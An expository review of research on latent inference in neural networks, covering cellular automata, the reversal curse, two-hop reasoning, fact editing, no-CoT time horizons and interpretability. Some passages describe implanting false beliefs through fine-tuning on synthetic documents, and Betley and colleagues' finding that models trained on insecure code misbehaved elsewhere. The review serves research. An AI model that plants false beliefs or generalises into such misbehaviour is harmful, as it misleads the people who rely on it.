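In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on cellular automata with 20 cells. Each cell's next state depended on its current state and those of the two cells on each side. There are about 4.3 billion such rules, and none of those used in the test appeared in training. Given ten states of an automaton, the model predicted 96% of cells correctly in the next state, 80% two steps ahead, and under 75% three or four steps ahead. Guessing would get about half right.

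The network can't skip the intermediate states just by matching patterns across two steps. The ten states in the input contain 180 examples of a cell updating once, which is usually enough to cover the 32 possible neighbourhoods. But a cell's state two steps ahead depends on nine cells, which can take 512 patterns, and the input contains only 160 examples of this.

When Burtsev supplied the rule in the input, accuracy was nearly perfect for one and two steps but fell to about 75% for three and four, so failure to infer the rule isn't the only cause of the errors either. Adding layers helped, at least when the model was also trained to predict the states in between. Predicting one step took 2 layers, and predicting two, three and four steps took at least 4, 7 and 10.

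*Beyond Memorization* (2025) repeats the test with a stricter measure that requires all 20 cells to be right. A four-layer transformer succeeded 95% of the time for one step, 40% for two, and less than 25% for three or four. Even with 16 layers, networks trained only on the final state did poorly at four steps. Training a four-layer network to write out each state in turn raised its accuracy above 90% for up to four steps. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer was enough for three steps when the network could write intermediate tokens.

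Making the network also predict the rule raised its accuracy three and four steps ahead from about 75% to 85% in Burtsev's study, but gave no such benefit in *Beyond Memorization*.

The later study also gave language models the task in words, as a game in which friends around a table raise or lower their hands. In an easy version with seven friends, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only slightly, from about 72% at one step ahead to 69% at four. No model exceeded 10% in a harder version with 20 friends. Those models are now old, and the software that extracted their answers was only about 80% accurate, so 72% may be close to the highest score possible on the test.

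### Small errors in long runs

A network that generates one state at a time needs to apply the rule only once per state, but its accuracy on each cell has to be almost perfect. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) gave networks eight states of an 8 × 8 grid and had them predict the next eight, a total of 512 cells. If a network gets each cell right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes only about 60% of runs without a mistake (0.999⁵¹² ≈ 0.60).

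A convolutional network, which computes each cell from a small surrounding patch, got 96.3% of cells right on rules absent from its training data, but only 18.9% of whole runs. The same design got every run right when trained on a single fixed rule, the Game of Life. So it could apply a rule stored in its weights, but could not reliably infer a new one from examples and use it.

Guo and Liu fixed most of this with a small change to the input. They gave a two-layer transformer each cell together with its neighbourhood in the previous state, so that each situation and its outcome were in the same place. The share of perfect runs on new rules rose from 25.8% to 99.9%. Adding layers without this change was less reliable, with 85.6% for four layers but 52.7% for eight.

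An ordinary two-layer transformer can also learn to gather this information by itself. In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on one- and two-dimensional automata, and the networks continued sequences from unseen deterministic rules almost perfectly. The first layer collects the cells that determine the next one. The second finds earlier places where the same arrangement occurred and copies what followed. Attention patterns and probes in the trained networks are consistent with this account.

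A network that works like this can predict correctly without forming a general statement of the rule. It copies an earlier example each time, so it has nothing to copy when an arrangement is new.

To test what happens without a precedent, Guo and Liu designed the rules so that a black cell and a white cell with the same number of black neighbours have opposite outcomes if that number is 3 or 4. A network that learns this pattern in training can work out what happens to a black cell with three black neighbours when the input shows only what happens to a white one. The improved two-layer transformer completed 73.2% of runs that required this inference and 99.9% of runs with a precedent. With four layers, it completed 97.2% of the runs that required the inference.

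## Adding facts to a language model and testing what follows from them

The networks in the last two sections learned only from data that researchers had written or simulated. A large language model has already trained on much of the internet, and nobody can list all the facts and conclusions in that text. To find out what such a model derives from a fact, researchers invent a new one. They fine-tune the model on sentences about a made-up person or creature, then ask about those sentences directly to confirm that the model recalls them. Then they ask for something that follows from the sentences but appears in none of them.

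### The reversal curse

The simplest consequence of a fact is the same fact stated in reverse. If Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts of this kind. They stated 30 facts with the name first and another 30 with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order.

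| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When tested in the reverse direction, from description to name, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra facts shown in both orders made no difference. But models could easily reverse a sentence when it appeared in the prompt.

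Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name, it named the child in only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and its training may have discouraged it from answering questions about private individuals.

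These models are long out of date, but the training method that causes the problem is still standard. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." adjusts the weights so that the name makes the description more probable. It never penalises the network for failing to predict the name from the description. Ordinary text makes up for this when it states a fact in both orders. But most facts are rarely mentioned, and *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem therefore persists even with trillions of tokens of training text.

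Berglund and colleagues caution that a model could in principle have drawn a conclusion in training and still not give it when asked, because language models learn to predict what people would write. This caution applies to all the experiments in this section.

### Training in both directions

As a remedy, Golovneva and colleagues propose training on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. Another remedy is to train the network to fill in hidden words. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained partly in this way, got about 80% of one set of reversals right, compared with 0% for Llama.

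In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined why hiding words helps. They used two kinds of model. A masked language model reads the whole sentence at once and fills in the blanks. The other kind reads from left to right, like most current models, but trains on a sentence with blanks followed by the full sentence. The training data for both also included many other facts in both orders. The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding the entity that answers the reversed question.

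| Facts | Masked language model | Left-to-right model with blanks | Either, with that entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense creatures | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows what produced the result. To fill the blank in "____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the network has to predict the name from the description, which is nearly the same task as the test question. Beyond that, it only has to infer the change of wording.

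Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect the network stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries. For 20 facts, they compared its activations at the point where it answers the forward question with those at the point where it answers the reversed one, and the two were far apart. In the left-to-right model, a linear probe couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reversal or to an unrelated fact. But the two questions have different answers, so the activations there might differ even if both answers came from a single record elsewhere in the network.

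Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in hidden words. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that, under certain assumptions, part of each training step on the forward question also reduces these models' error on the reversed one.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got language models to reverse facts without training them on the reversed versions. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, a technique called the identity bridge that had helped small transformers combine two facts. A model with a billion weights then got 50% of reversals right, compared with almost none before.

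Their proof for a one-layer network suggests why this works. In a simplified version, training on "Alice's husband is Bob" makes the input "Alice" favour the output "Bob", and the identity sentences make each name favour itself. That leaves one strength, x, which no training sentence fixes:

| Input | Favours "Alice" | Favours "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice" | 1 | 1 |
| "Bob" | x | 1 |

Training tends to produce grids with a small nuclear norm, which is lower when the rows share a pattern. Here the norm is about 2.24 if x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 if x = 1, so training raises x and the model comes to favour "Alice" when given "Bob". Without the identity sentences, only the top right entry would have to be 1, and the norm would be smallest with zeros everywhere else.

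The proof also assumes that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so the network starts with the information that one relation reverses the other. A pretrained model may well have learned this from other text, but half the reversals still failed.

### Two facts learned separately

Balesni and colleagues tested whether large models can combine two facts added in training, whereas a reversal needs only one. They used 693 invented couples. One training document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To give the models a chance to learn to combine such facts, the training data for 450 couples also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. The researchers then tested the models on the same question about the other 243 couples.

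Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all recalled the individual facts and usually combined them when they could write out the steps, but all four scored at chance when they had to answer immediately. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues could measure the probability of each answer, and the correct city was no more probable than a random one.

Two attempts to repair this failed. One was meant to force the network to store the first fact in lower layers and the second fact in higher ones. The other rewarded the network for representing the bridge entity, such as Hay, partway through its layers. The network learned to do this for the couples in the training questions but not for new ones.

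Other ways of supplying the facts worked better:

| Source of the two facts | Immediate answers |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one from original training | About 20% correct, where chance is near zero |

When the two facts appear in the same document, a model may succeed without any reasoning. If it trains on a text that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing, it could learn to associate "Russ" with "Showing". One of the researchers was sympathetic to this objection when a reader raised it, and wished they had included a control for it. When facts about ten other couples separated the two sentences, accuracy fell to chance, although the model still gave the right city a somewhat higher probability than a random one.

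The result in the last row is harder to explain away. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned about Scala from its original training text, but no text connected Nadia with Martin Odersky, Scala's creator. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the facts from its original training, so it knew both facts for roughly 64% of questions. If all its correct two-hop answers came from these questions, it combined the two facts in about 31% of them, a compositionality gap of 69%.

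Small transformers trained from scratch showed a similar pattern, failing mainly when the second fact had never been combined with another in training. Ordinary text may combine the fact about Scala's creator with many others, but it never does this with an invented spouse's birthplace.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a related cause may be a mismatch between the internal numbers for "Hay" as an answer and those the network needs to look up Hay's birthplace. Fu and colleagues later found this kind of mismatch in a looped network. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports a similar idea by measuring how much networks of different sizes can learn. A network seems to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions silently, but not to answer them with written steps.

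The first version of the paper, *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), reported a complete failure to combine separately learned facts and conjectured that current models lacked any general ability to do so. It noted that this might make AI agents easier to oversee, since they would have to plan in writing. The later experiment with real programming languages contradicted the conjecture, because a model combined two facts from separate sources without writing out any intermediate steps. The revised paper drops the word "curse" and says the original result may have been a product of the artificial set-up. More recent models also answer many two-hop questions about real facts, with Gemini 3 Pro reaching 60% in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*.

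### The same facts in the prompt

Balesni and colleagues' models combined facts in the prompt more easily than facts from separate training documents. Lampinen and colleagues, whose comparison of reversals is described above, also found that having the facts in the prompt helped with longer inferences. One of their datasets consists of syllogisms about nonsense creatures. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than chance after fine-tuning on the premises, and much better still with the premises in its prompt.

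They also built a larger world from 110 real categories of animals and objects, replacing the content words with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". From "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", the model had to infer that gruds are rony. Putting the text in the prompt again worked moderately better than training on it. But it helped very little with categories for which the text gave only the larger category they belonged to, so a model can miss consequences of a text even when the text is in its prompt.

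One likely reason for the prompt's advantage is that the network's attention steps can use both sentences directly, without retrieving the facts from its weights. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though, because Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model. For the largest datasets, they also put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model performed worse with longer prompts.

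### Changing a fact the model already holds

Editing a real fact, unlike adding one about an invented person, contradicts something the model has already learned, so the consequences of the old fact have to change too. Early editing methods altered selected weights so that a model would, for example, name a different British prime minister. In 2023 two groups tested what else the edits changed.

Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it, which they called ripple effects. For example, if an edit makes Jack the son of Johnny Depp, Jack should also become the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The leading editing methods failed to make such changes consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues edited facts such as who the British prime minister is, then asked multi-hop questions that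 depend on them, such as who is married to the British prime minister. The edited models could state the new fact but usually failed to use it to answer these questions.

A failure of this kind has two possible causes. The model may be unable to combine the edited fact with what it has learned about the new prime minister's marriage. Or the old answer may have appeared so often in the training data that the model recalls "the prime minister's wife" as a single fact, which the edit did not change. In that case, memorisation can make the model look worse at inference than it is, though it usually has the opposite effect.

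### Training on the consequences

If a model can draw a conclusion from text in its prompt but not from what it learned in training, one remedy is to have it write out the conclusion from the prompt and then train it on the result. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse each training sentence individually. They also gave it the whole training set, singled out one document, and asked it to write out what followed from combining that document with the others. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these additions raised accuracy on the celebrity reversals from almost zero to nearly perfect. On many of the other tests, this fine-tuning worked better than putting the original text in the prompt.

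Deductive closure training is an earlier version of the same idea, which Akyürek and colleagues introduced in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024). They want a model to meet two conditions. If it finds both P and Q probable, the two must be compatible. If it finds P probable and P implies Q, it must find Q probable as well. The procedure has four steps:

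1. Start with seed documents, which may come from a trusted source, from a user or from the model itself.
2. Have the model write statements that follow from each seed or contradict it.
3. Have the model judge which statements are true, taking account of how they fit together.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

For example, to implant the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom, a user would supply it as a seed. The model might then write "The UK is famous for country music", and later train on that sentence too. With trusted seeds, the method improved accuracy by 3% to 26% on tests of fact-checking, edited facts and reversals. With seeds the model wrote itself, fact-checking accuracy improved by 12%.

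These gains are useful, but they don't show that fine-tuning itself has become better at deduction. The model makes the inference while the premises are in its prompt, and at test time it may only have to recall the conclusion. The method also can't cover every consequence, because the full deductive closure is infinite, so someone has to choose which ones to write down. Any mistaken inferences enter the weights along with the correct ones.

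Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on many machine-written documents that treated a false claim as true, then measured how far the implanted belief spread. Their tests included rough numerical estimates several logical steps removed from the claim. The implanted claims often behaved much like real knowledge, whereas direct edits to the weights produced shallower changes. Claims that contradicted basic facts about the world remained fragile. These results are more encouraging than the editing results of 2023. However, documents that treat a claim as true tend to mention some of its implications, so it is hard to say how many answers the models derived and how many they repeated from the documents.

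### Patterns nobody wrote down

Models can also learn patterns that no single training document contains. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and a place identified only by a code number. A model could then identify the place as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, with no written reasoning and no distances in the prompt. In another test, models trained on individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. This ability, which Evans describes as the inductive form of out-of-context reasoning, was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns.

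A model can identify Paris from scattered distances but can't work out where Russ's spouse was born, possibly because of what training rewards. Treating the coded place as Paris reduces the network's training error, because it can then use what it has learned about Paris to predict the distances. Connecting Russ with Showing doesn't help it predict either "Russ is married to Hay" or "Hay was born in Showing". On this account, training favours inferences that help predict the training text, but not those that only help answer later questions.

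Deduction could be easier when a model learns many connected facts, because each fact helps to predict others. This would fit Lampinen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning produced correct reversals in a world of related categories. In an informal experiment, a reader of Balesni and colleagues' work trained a small language model on sets of six matching items, such as a country, a colour and an animal. After training on 12 of the 30 possible links, the model could fill in the rest, though another model failed when the reader used a lighter form of fine-tuning.

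Training a model on a narrow task can affect its behaviour well beyond that task. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) summarises several cases that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Models trained to write insecure computer code could say that their code was insecure, and some began to behave badly in situations unrelated to programming. A model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act in other ways as though it were living in the 19th century.

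Terry's own experiment gives a reason to be cautious about describing these results as inferences, in which the model concludes from the bird names that the year must be about 1850. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams from coastal American states and another to name teams from the South, using fewer than 100 examples for each. He predicted that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies changed their political answers, but in much the same way and without a clear lean in either direction. Terry suggests that they may have learned to express opinions of any kind, or just become less coherent. If he had tested only the Southern copy and only on gun rights, which it supported more strongly than before, the model would have appeared to infer political views from region.

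A model may reach a correct conclusion by association rather than deduction. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might produce "All X include Z" because those words tend to occur together. The same association gives a wrong answer if "all" becomes "some", since some X may include Y and some Y include Z without any X including Z. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a network learns that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, then that Mike lives in Japan, and infers that Mike speaks Japanese. The calculation in their one-layer network depends only on which symbols occur together, so if the first person also played chess, the network would infer just as readily that Mike plays chess.

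Whether this counts as inference depends partly on the definition, since people also generalise from examples, sometimes badly. For predicting what a model will do, it is more useful to test whether its conclusions change when the logic changes but the words stay nearly the same. Researchers could train a model on valid and invalid syllogisms with matching vocabulary, or on true rules alongside coincidences that fit the examples equally well. A model that accepts the invalid conclusions as often as the valid ones is relying on associations, however high its score on the valid ones.

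## Language models answering without written reasoning

Researchers can control what a model has learned by teaching it invented facts, but models combine these less readily than facts from their original training. To test what a large model can infer from ordinary knowledge, researchers ask it about real people and things and don't let it write any steps before its answer. They also look inside the network to see whether the intermediate answer appears there and whether the final answer depends on it.

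### How tests suppress written steps

Researchers can tell a model to answer at once, limit the length of its reply, switch off its reasoning mode, or force the reply into a format with room only for the answer. They can also begin the reply themselves with words such as "Answer:", so that the next token has to belong to the answer. They mark any reply that still contains reasoning as wrong or exclude it from the test.

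A one-token answer comes from a single forward pass, so any intermediate result existed only as numbers inside the network. Suppose a model immediately answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It may have combined two facts, recalled a link between Dallas and Austin, or guessed a well-known Texan city. Suppressing written steps doesn't show which of these happened, so the test measures latent reasoning only if the researchers also rule out shortcuts. Longer answers make the test slightly less strict, because the model gets another forward pass for each token.

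Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt therefore wrote the start of each reply through an outside service and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it. He warns that this unusual set-up may lower the scores. There is also a small chance that the service sometimes left out reasoning that had taken place, which would make the scores too high.

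### Two-hop questions without shortcuts

On Yang and colleagues' filtered questions, whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document, accuracy depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. Among two-hop questions whose component facts they knew, the best models answered 80% correctly when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year, as in the question about the Olympics and Scarlett Johansson's birth. These percentages equal 100% minus the compositionality gap. The models did much better when they could write out their steps.

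The figure for countries rests on few questions, because the bridge entity is a year in nearly all of the filtered set, but the difference is too large to ignore. A plausible reason is that text about a city or a company often mentions its country, whereas text about an actor seldom mentions her year of birth. Yang and colleagues also found that the networks built a readable internal representation of the bridge entity more often for the kinds of question they answered well.

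These models date from 2024, and an intermediate answer that is a number has since become less of an obstacle. Nearly all of Greenblatt's questions involve one, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + (atomic number of Technetium))?" He chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which a model can treat as another name for Andrew Johnson without looking anything up.

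| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler consists of the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. It contains no information about the answer, but the network processes every token in the prompt, so the extra tokens give it more positions to compute at, though not more layers. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as the filler.

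The figures are shares of all questions, so a forgotten fact counts as a failure. They also depend on the choice of facts. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Opus 4 also did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so progress was uneven. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

Facts are easier to combine when neither depends on the other. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of questions right when it had to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. It can look up both numbers at the same time, much as small transformers could look up two people's ages to compare them. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. For example, Euler died at 76 and a cube has six faces, so the element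 is number 82, lead. Opus 4.5 got this wrong in all 128 attempts. It had almost certainly learned that element 82 is lead, but it could use the sum only after calculating it, and by then few layers may have remained to look up the element. Gemini 3 Pro got 36.0% of such questions right, compared with 89.0% of plain sums.

Greenblatt also put the facts in the prompt, as tables listing every possible value for each hop. With the question and tables repeated, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So its layers can carry out at least three dependent lookups in one pass. Retrieving facts from the weights in the right order seems to be harder.

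Smaller models struggle to combine facts even when the prompt states them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test with a prompt of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for a birth year that the model can find only by combining two of these facts. Only the transformers with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, did better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. They scored about 50%, as a model would if it worked out a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. Rewording the prompt didn't help, and neither did several changes to the architecture. These were experimental models with only general-purpose training, far smaller than the commercial ones, so the result suggests that the ability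 to combine two facts without written reasoning emerges late as models are scaled up.

### Capacity in human minutes

Two-hop questions test one narrow kind of inference. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) measured how much work a model can do without a chain of thought across many kinds of task. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), questions from 43 benchmarks on subjects including mathematics, programming, general knowledge and the use of software tools. Prompts and fixed output formats kept each model from writing any reasoning before its answer.

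To compare such different questions, the researchers estimated each one's difficulty in two ways. The first was the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, paper and pencil. Some benchmarks came with these times, the researchers ran small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The second was the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight. The researchers dropped any question that o3-mini never solved.

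They then fitted a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the curve is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a question, b is how steeply accuracy falls as questions get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t = h, the model has a 50% chance of being right. If h were 3 minutes and b were 1, for example, the model would get 80% of 45-second questions right but only 20% of 12-minute ones.

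| Measure of difficulty | 50% horizon of GPT-5.5 | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | About 3 minutes | 373 days | 167–691 days |
| Reasoning tokens of o3-mini | About 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341–571 days |

The interval for human time is very wide. A doubling time of 373 days would multiply the horizon by about four over two years, but the ends of the interval would multiply it by about two and 21. The interval for tokens is narrower partly because Ward and colleagues did not model uncertainty in the token counts. The trend hardly changed when they dropped any single model or kept only questions with measured human times. Within individual subjects, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days. Horizons for software tasks in which models may write out their reasoning have doubled about twice as fast.

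A question that takes a person three minutes may require less reasoning from a model, because some of the benchmarks ask for facts that a model may remember but a person would have to work out. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that the horizon tracks reasoning "well, but imperfectly" because so many of the questions demand it. A person's time also does not measure how many of the steps depended on one another, which is what matters most in a network with a fixed number of layers. A long list of independent sums takes a person several minutes, but a network could do many of them in parallel.

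The estimate may also be too low. Models trained to reason before they answer rarely have to answer immediately, and Ward and colleagues expect that being unused to it lowers their scores. Better prompts might raise the scores, as Greenblatt's filler did. The horizon is therefore best read as a rough lower limit on what GPT-5.5 could do on this mixture of questions without written reasoning.

### Replacing the intermediate answer

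A score can't show how the model reached an answer. Reading the bridge entity from the network's internal numbers helps, but the network might represent Texas whenever a prompt mentions Dallas and never use it. To find out whether the answer depends on that representation, researchers change it and watch what happens. With the Dallas question, this takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the Dallas question and find the internal numbers that represent Texas.
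2. Run it on the same question about Oakland and find the numbers that represent California.
3. Run the Dallas question again, but partway through the layers suppress the numbers for Texas and put in those for California.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the answer.

If the network uses the bridge entity to look up the capital, it should now answer "Sacramento", although the prompt still contains "Dallas". If it maps Dallas directly to Austin, the swap should make little difference.

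Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a replacement model to imitate the original's neurons with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others. The resulting map led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

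The map describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

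The swap is stronger evidence than the suppression because many kinds of damage could stop a network from outputting "Austin", but few would make it output "Sacramento" instead. The same method also worked with places that are not American states, though it took a stronger intervention to change the answer.

The map also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step inference and the shortcut both contributed to the answer. The shortcut is unsurprising, since Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, and Yang and colleagues' filters would have excluded the question. Lindsey and colleagues present the case as proof that the mechanism exists, and don't claim that it is typical. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

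Zhang and colleagues, whose small transformers failed when the second fact was isolated, used a variant of the swap in which the answer should stay the same. For a question such as "Where does Ann's friend work?", where the friend is Ben, they replaced the network's internal numbers for Ben with the numbers it produced for Ben in a different fact, such as "Carl's brother is Ben". If the network represents Ben the same way in both cases, it should still find his workplace. Early in training it usually didn't. The replacement began to work at about the time the network began to answer new two-hop questions, which suggests that a shared representation lets it combine facts it has never seen together. To confirm that the network was using these numbers, they also replaced them with random noise, and accuracy dropped.

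### When the first answer comes too late

The small transformers described earlier often found the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed evidence of this problem in large pretrained models. It tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion weights, all now old, on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Here the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

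To find where Lennon appears, the researchers copied the model's internal numbers at the word "Imagine" into a second prompt, where they filled a blank item after a list of names with short descriptions. If the model then described John Lennon, the researchers counted him as present in the numbers. They repeated this for every layer. The method worked for 46% to 75% of the questions that the models answered correctly, depending on the model.

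The bridge entity usually appeared at the word "Imagine" in the early layers, and the answer appeared later, at the last word of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, these are the average layers at which each could first be read:

| | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Final answer | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The model had learned both component facts for every question in the right-hand column. On those questions, the bridge entity appeared three layers later, which fits the idea that the network ran out of suitable layers. Results from the other models support this idea less. In two of the six, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on the questions they got wrong, and in Llama 2 7B the delay was only 0.2 layers.

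Biran and colleagues tested the idea directly with a method they call back-patching. They took the internal numbers from a later layer, put them into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the network from there. This lets the network use its early layers a second time, with no new information or training. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

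These percentages overstate how often the repair would work in practice. Biran and colleagues counted a success if any combination of a later and an earlier layer produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such combinations. With so many attempts, some successes may be luck. One could test this by inserting numbers from an unrelated question in just as many ways and counting the right answers. But the result agrees with the controlled experiments on small transformers, where running the same layers again also helped.

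*Hopping Too Late* allows that models may reach the answer by other routes, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether successive hops match successive layers in large models.

### Computing the intermediate answer or going straight to the end

In October 2025, Khandelwal and Pavlick asked how often models take the route that Biran and colleagues had looked for. They wrote the answer to each task as g(f(x)). If x is a film, for instance, f(x) is its director and g(f(x)) is the director's year of birth. They looked for f(x) inside Llama 3 3B on questions where the model answered both steps and the combined question correctly.

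The main tool is the logit lens, which converts the internal numbers at one layer into a ranking of output tokens, as though that layer were the last. If a question asks for a year that depends on who directed a film, and "Spielberg" ranks near the top at a middle layer while a year does at the last, the network has probably identified the director as a step toward finding the year.

The results differed sharply between tasks. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite nearly always appeared first, but when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never did. Two other tasks were identical except that one added 10 to a number before doubling it and the other added 100, yet the lens showed the intermediate sum for only one of them. Across all the examples, 82% had either a very weak or a strong sign of the intermediate value.

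Khandelwal and Pavlick found that one property of a task largely predicted which route the model took. A network represents each input token as a list of numbers e(x), and scores each possible output y by comparing its final numbers with another list, u(y). For some tasks, there is a single list v such that

e(x) + v ≈ u(g(f(x)))

for most inputs x. A network can then get close to the answer by adding the same v every time, without working out f(x). The better this approximation fitted a task, the less sign there was of the intermediate value. The fit accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in Llama 3 3B, and for a similar share in the other models they tested.

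The direct route, which skips the intermediate value, was only slightly less accurate than the two-step route. Across tasks, the presence of the intermediate value explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy. So a model can answer many combined questions correctly without performing the inference they are meant to test. The choice of route should matter more for new combinations. A network that finds a film's director could then retrieve any other fact it has stored about that person, whereas a network that goes straight from films to years gets only the year. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the two-step route to generalise better, but they did not test this.

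The study may exaggerate the role of the direct route for two reasons. First, its prompts never named the two relations, and a question that mentions "the director of" might well lead the model to work in steps. Second, the logit lens can miss a value that the network represents in some other form. This second concern is smaller because Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with another way of reading the network and with a causal intervention.

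### Whether a circuit is the only one

Researchers often use the term "circuit" for the parts of a network that produce a particular answer and the connections between them. The interpretability company Goodfire published an example in 2026. It asked Qwen3-32B a riddle whose answer requires two steps, from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to his father's killer, Scar. Removing 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

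In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026), Ömer Tekin Yavuz examined how much such a result explains by repeating this kind of experiment on smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one.

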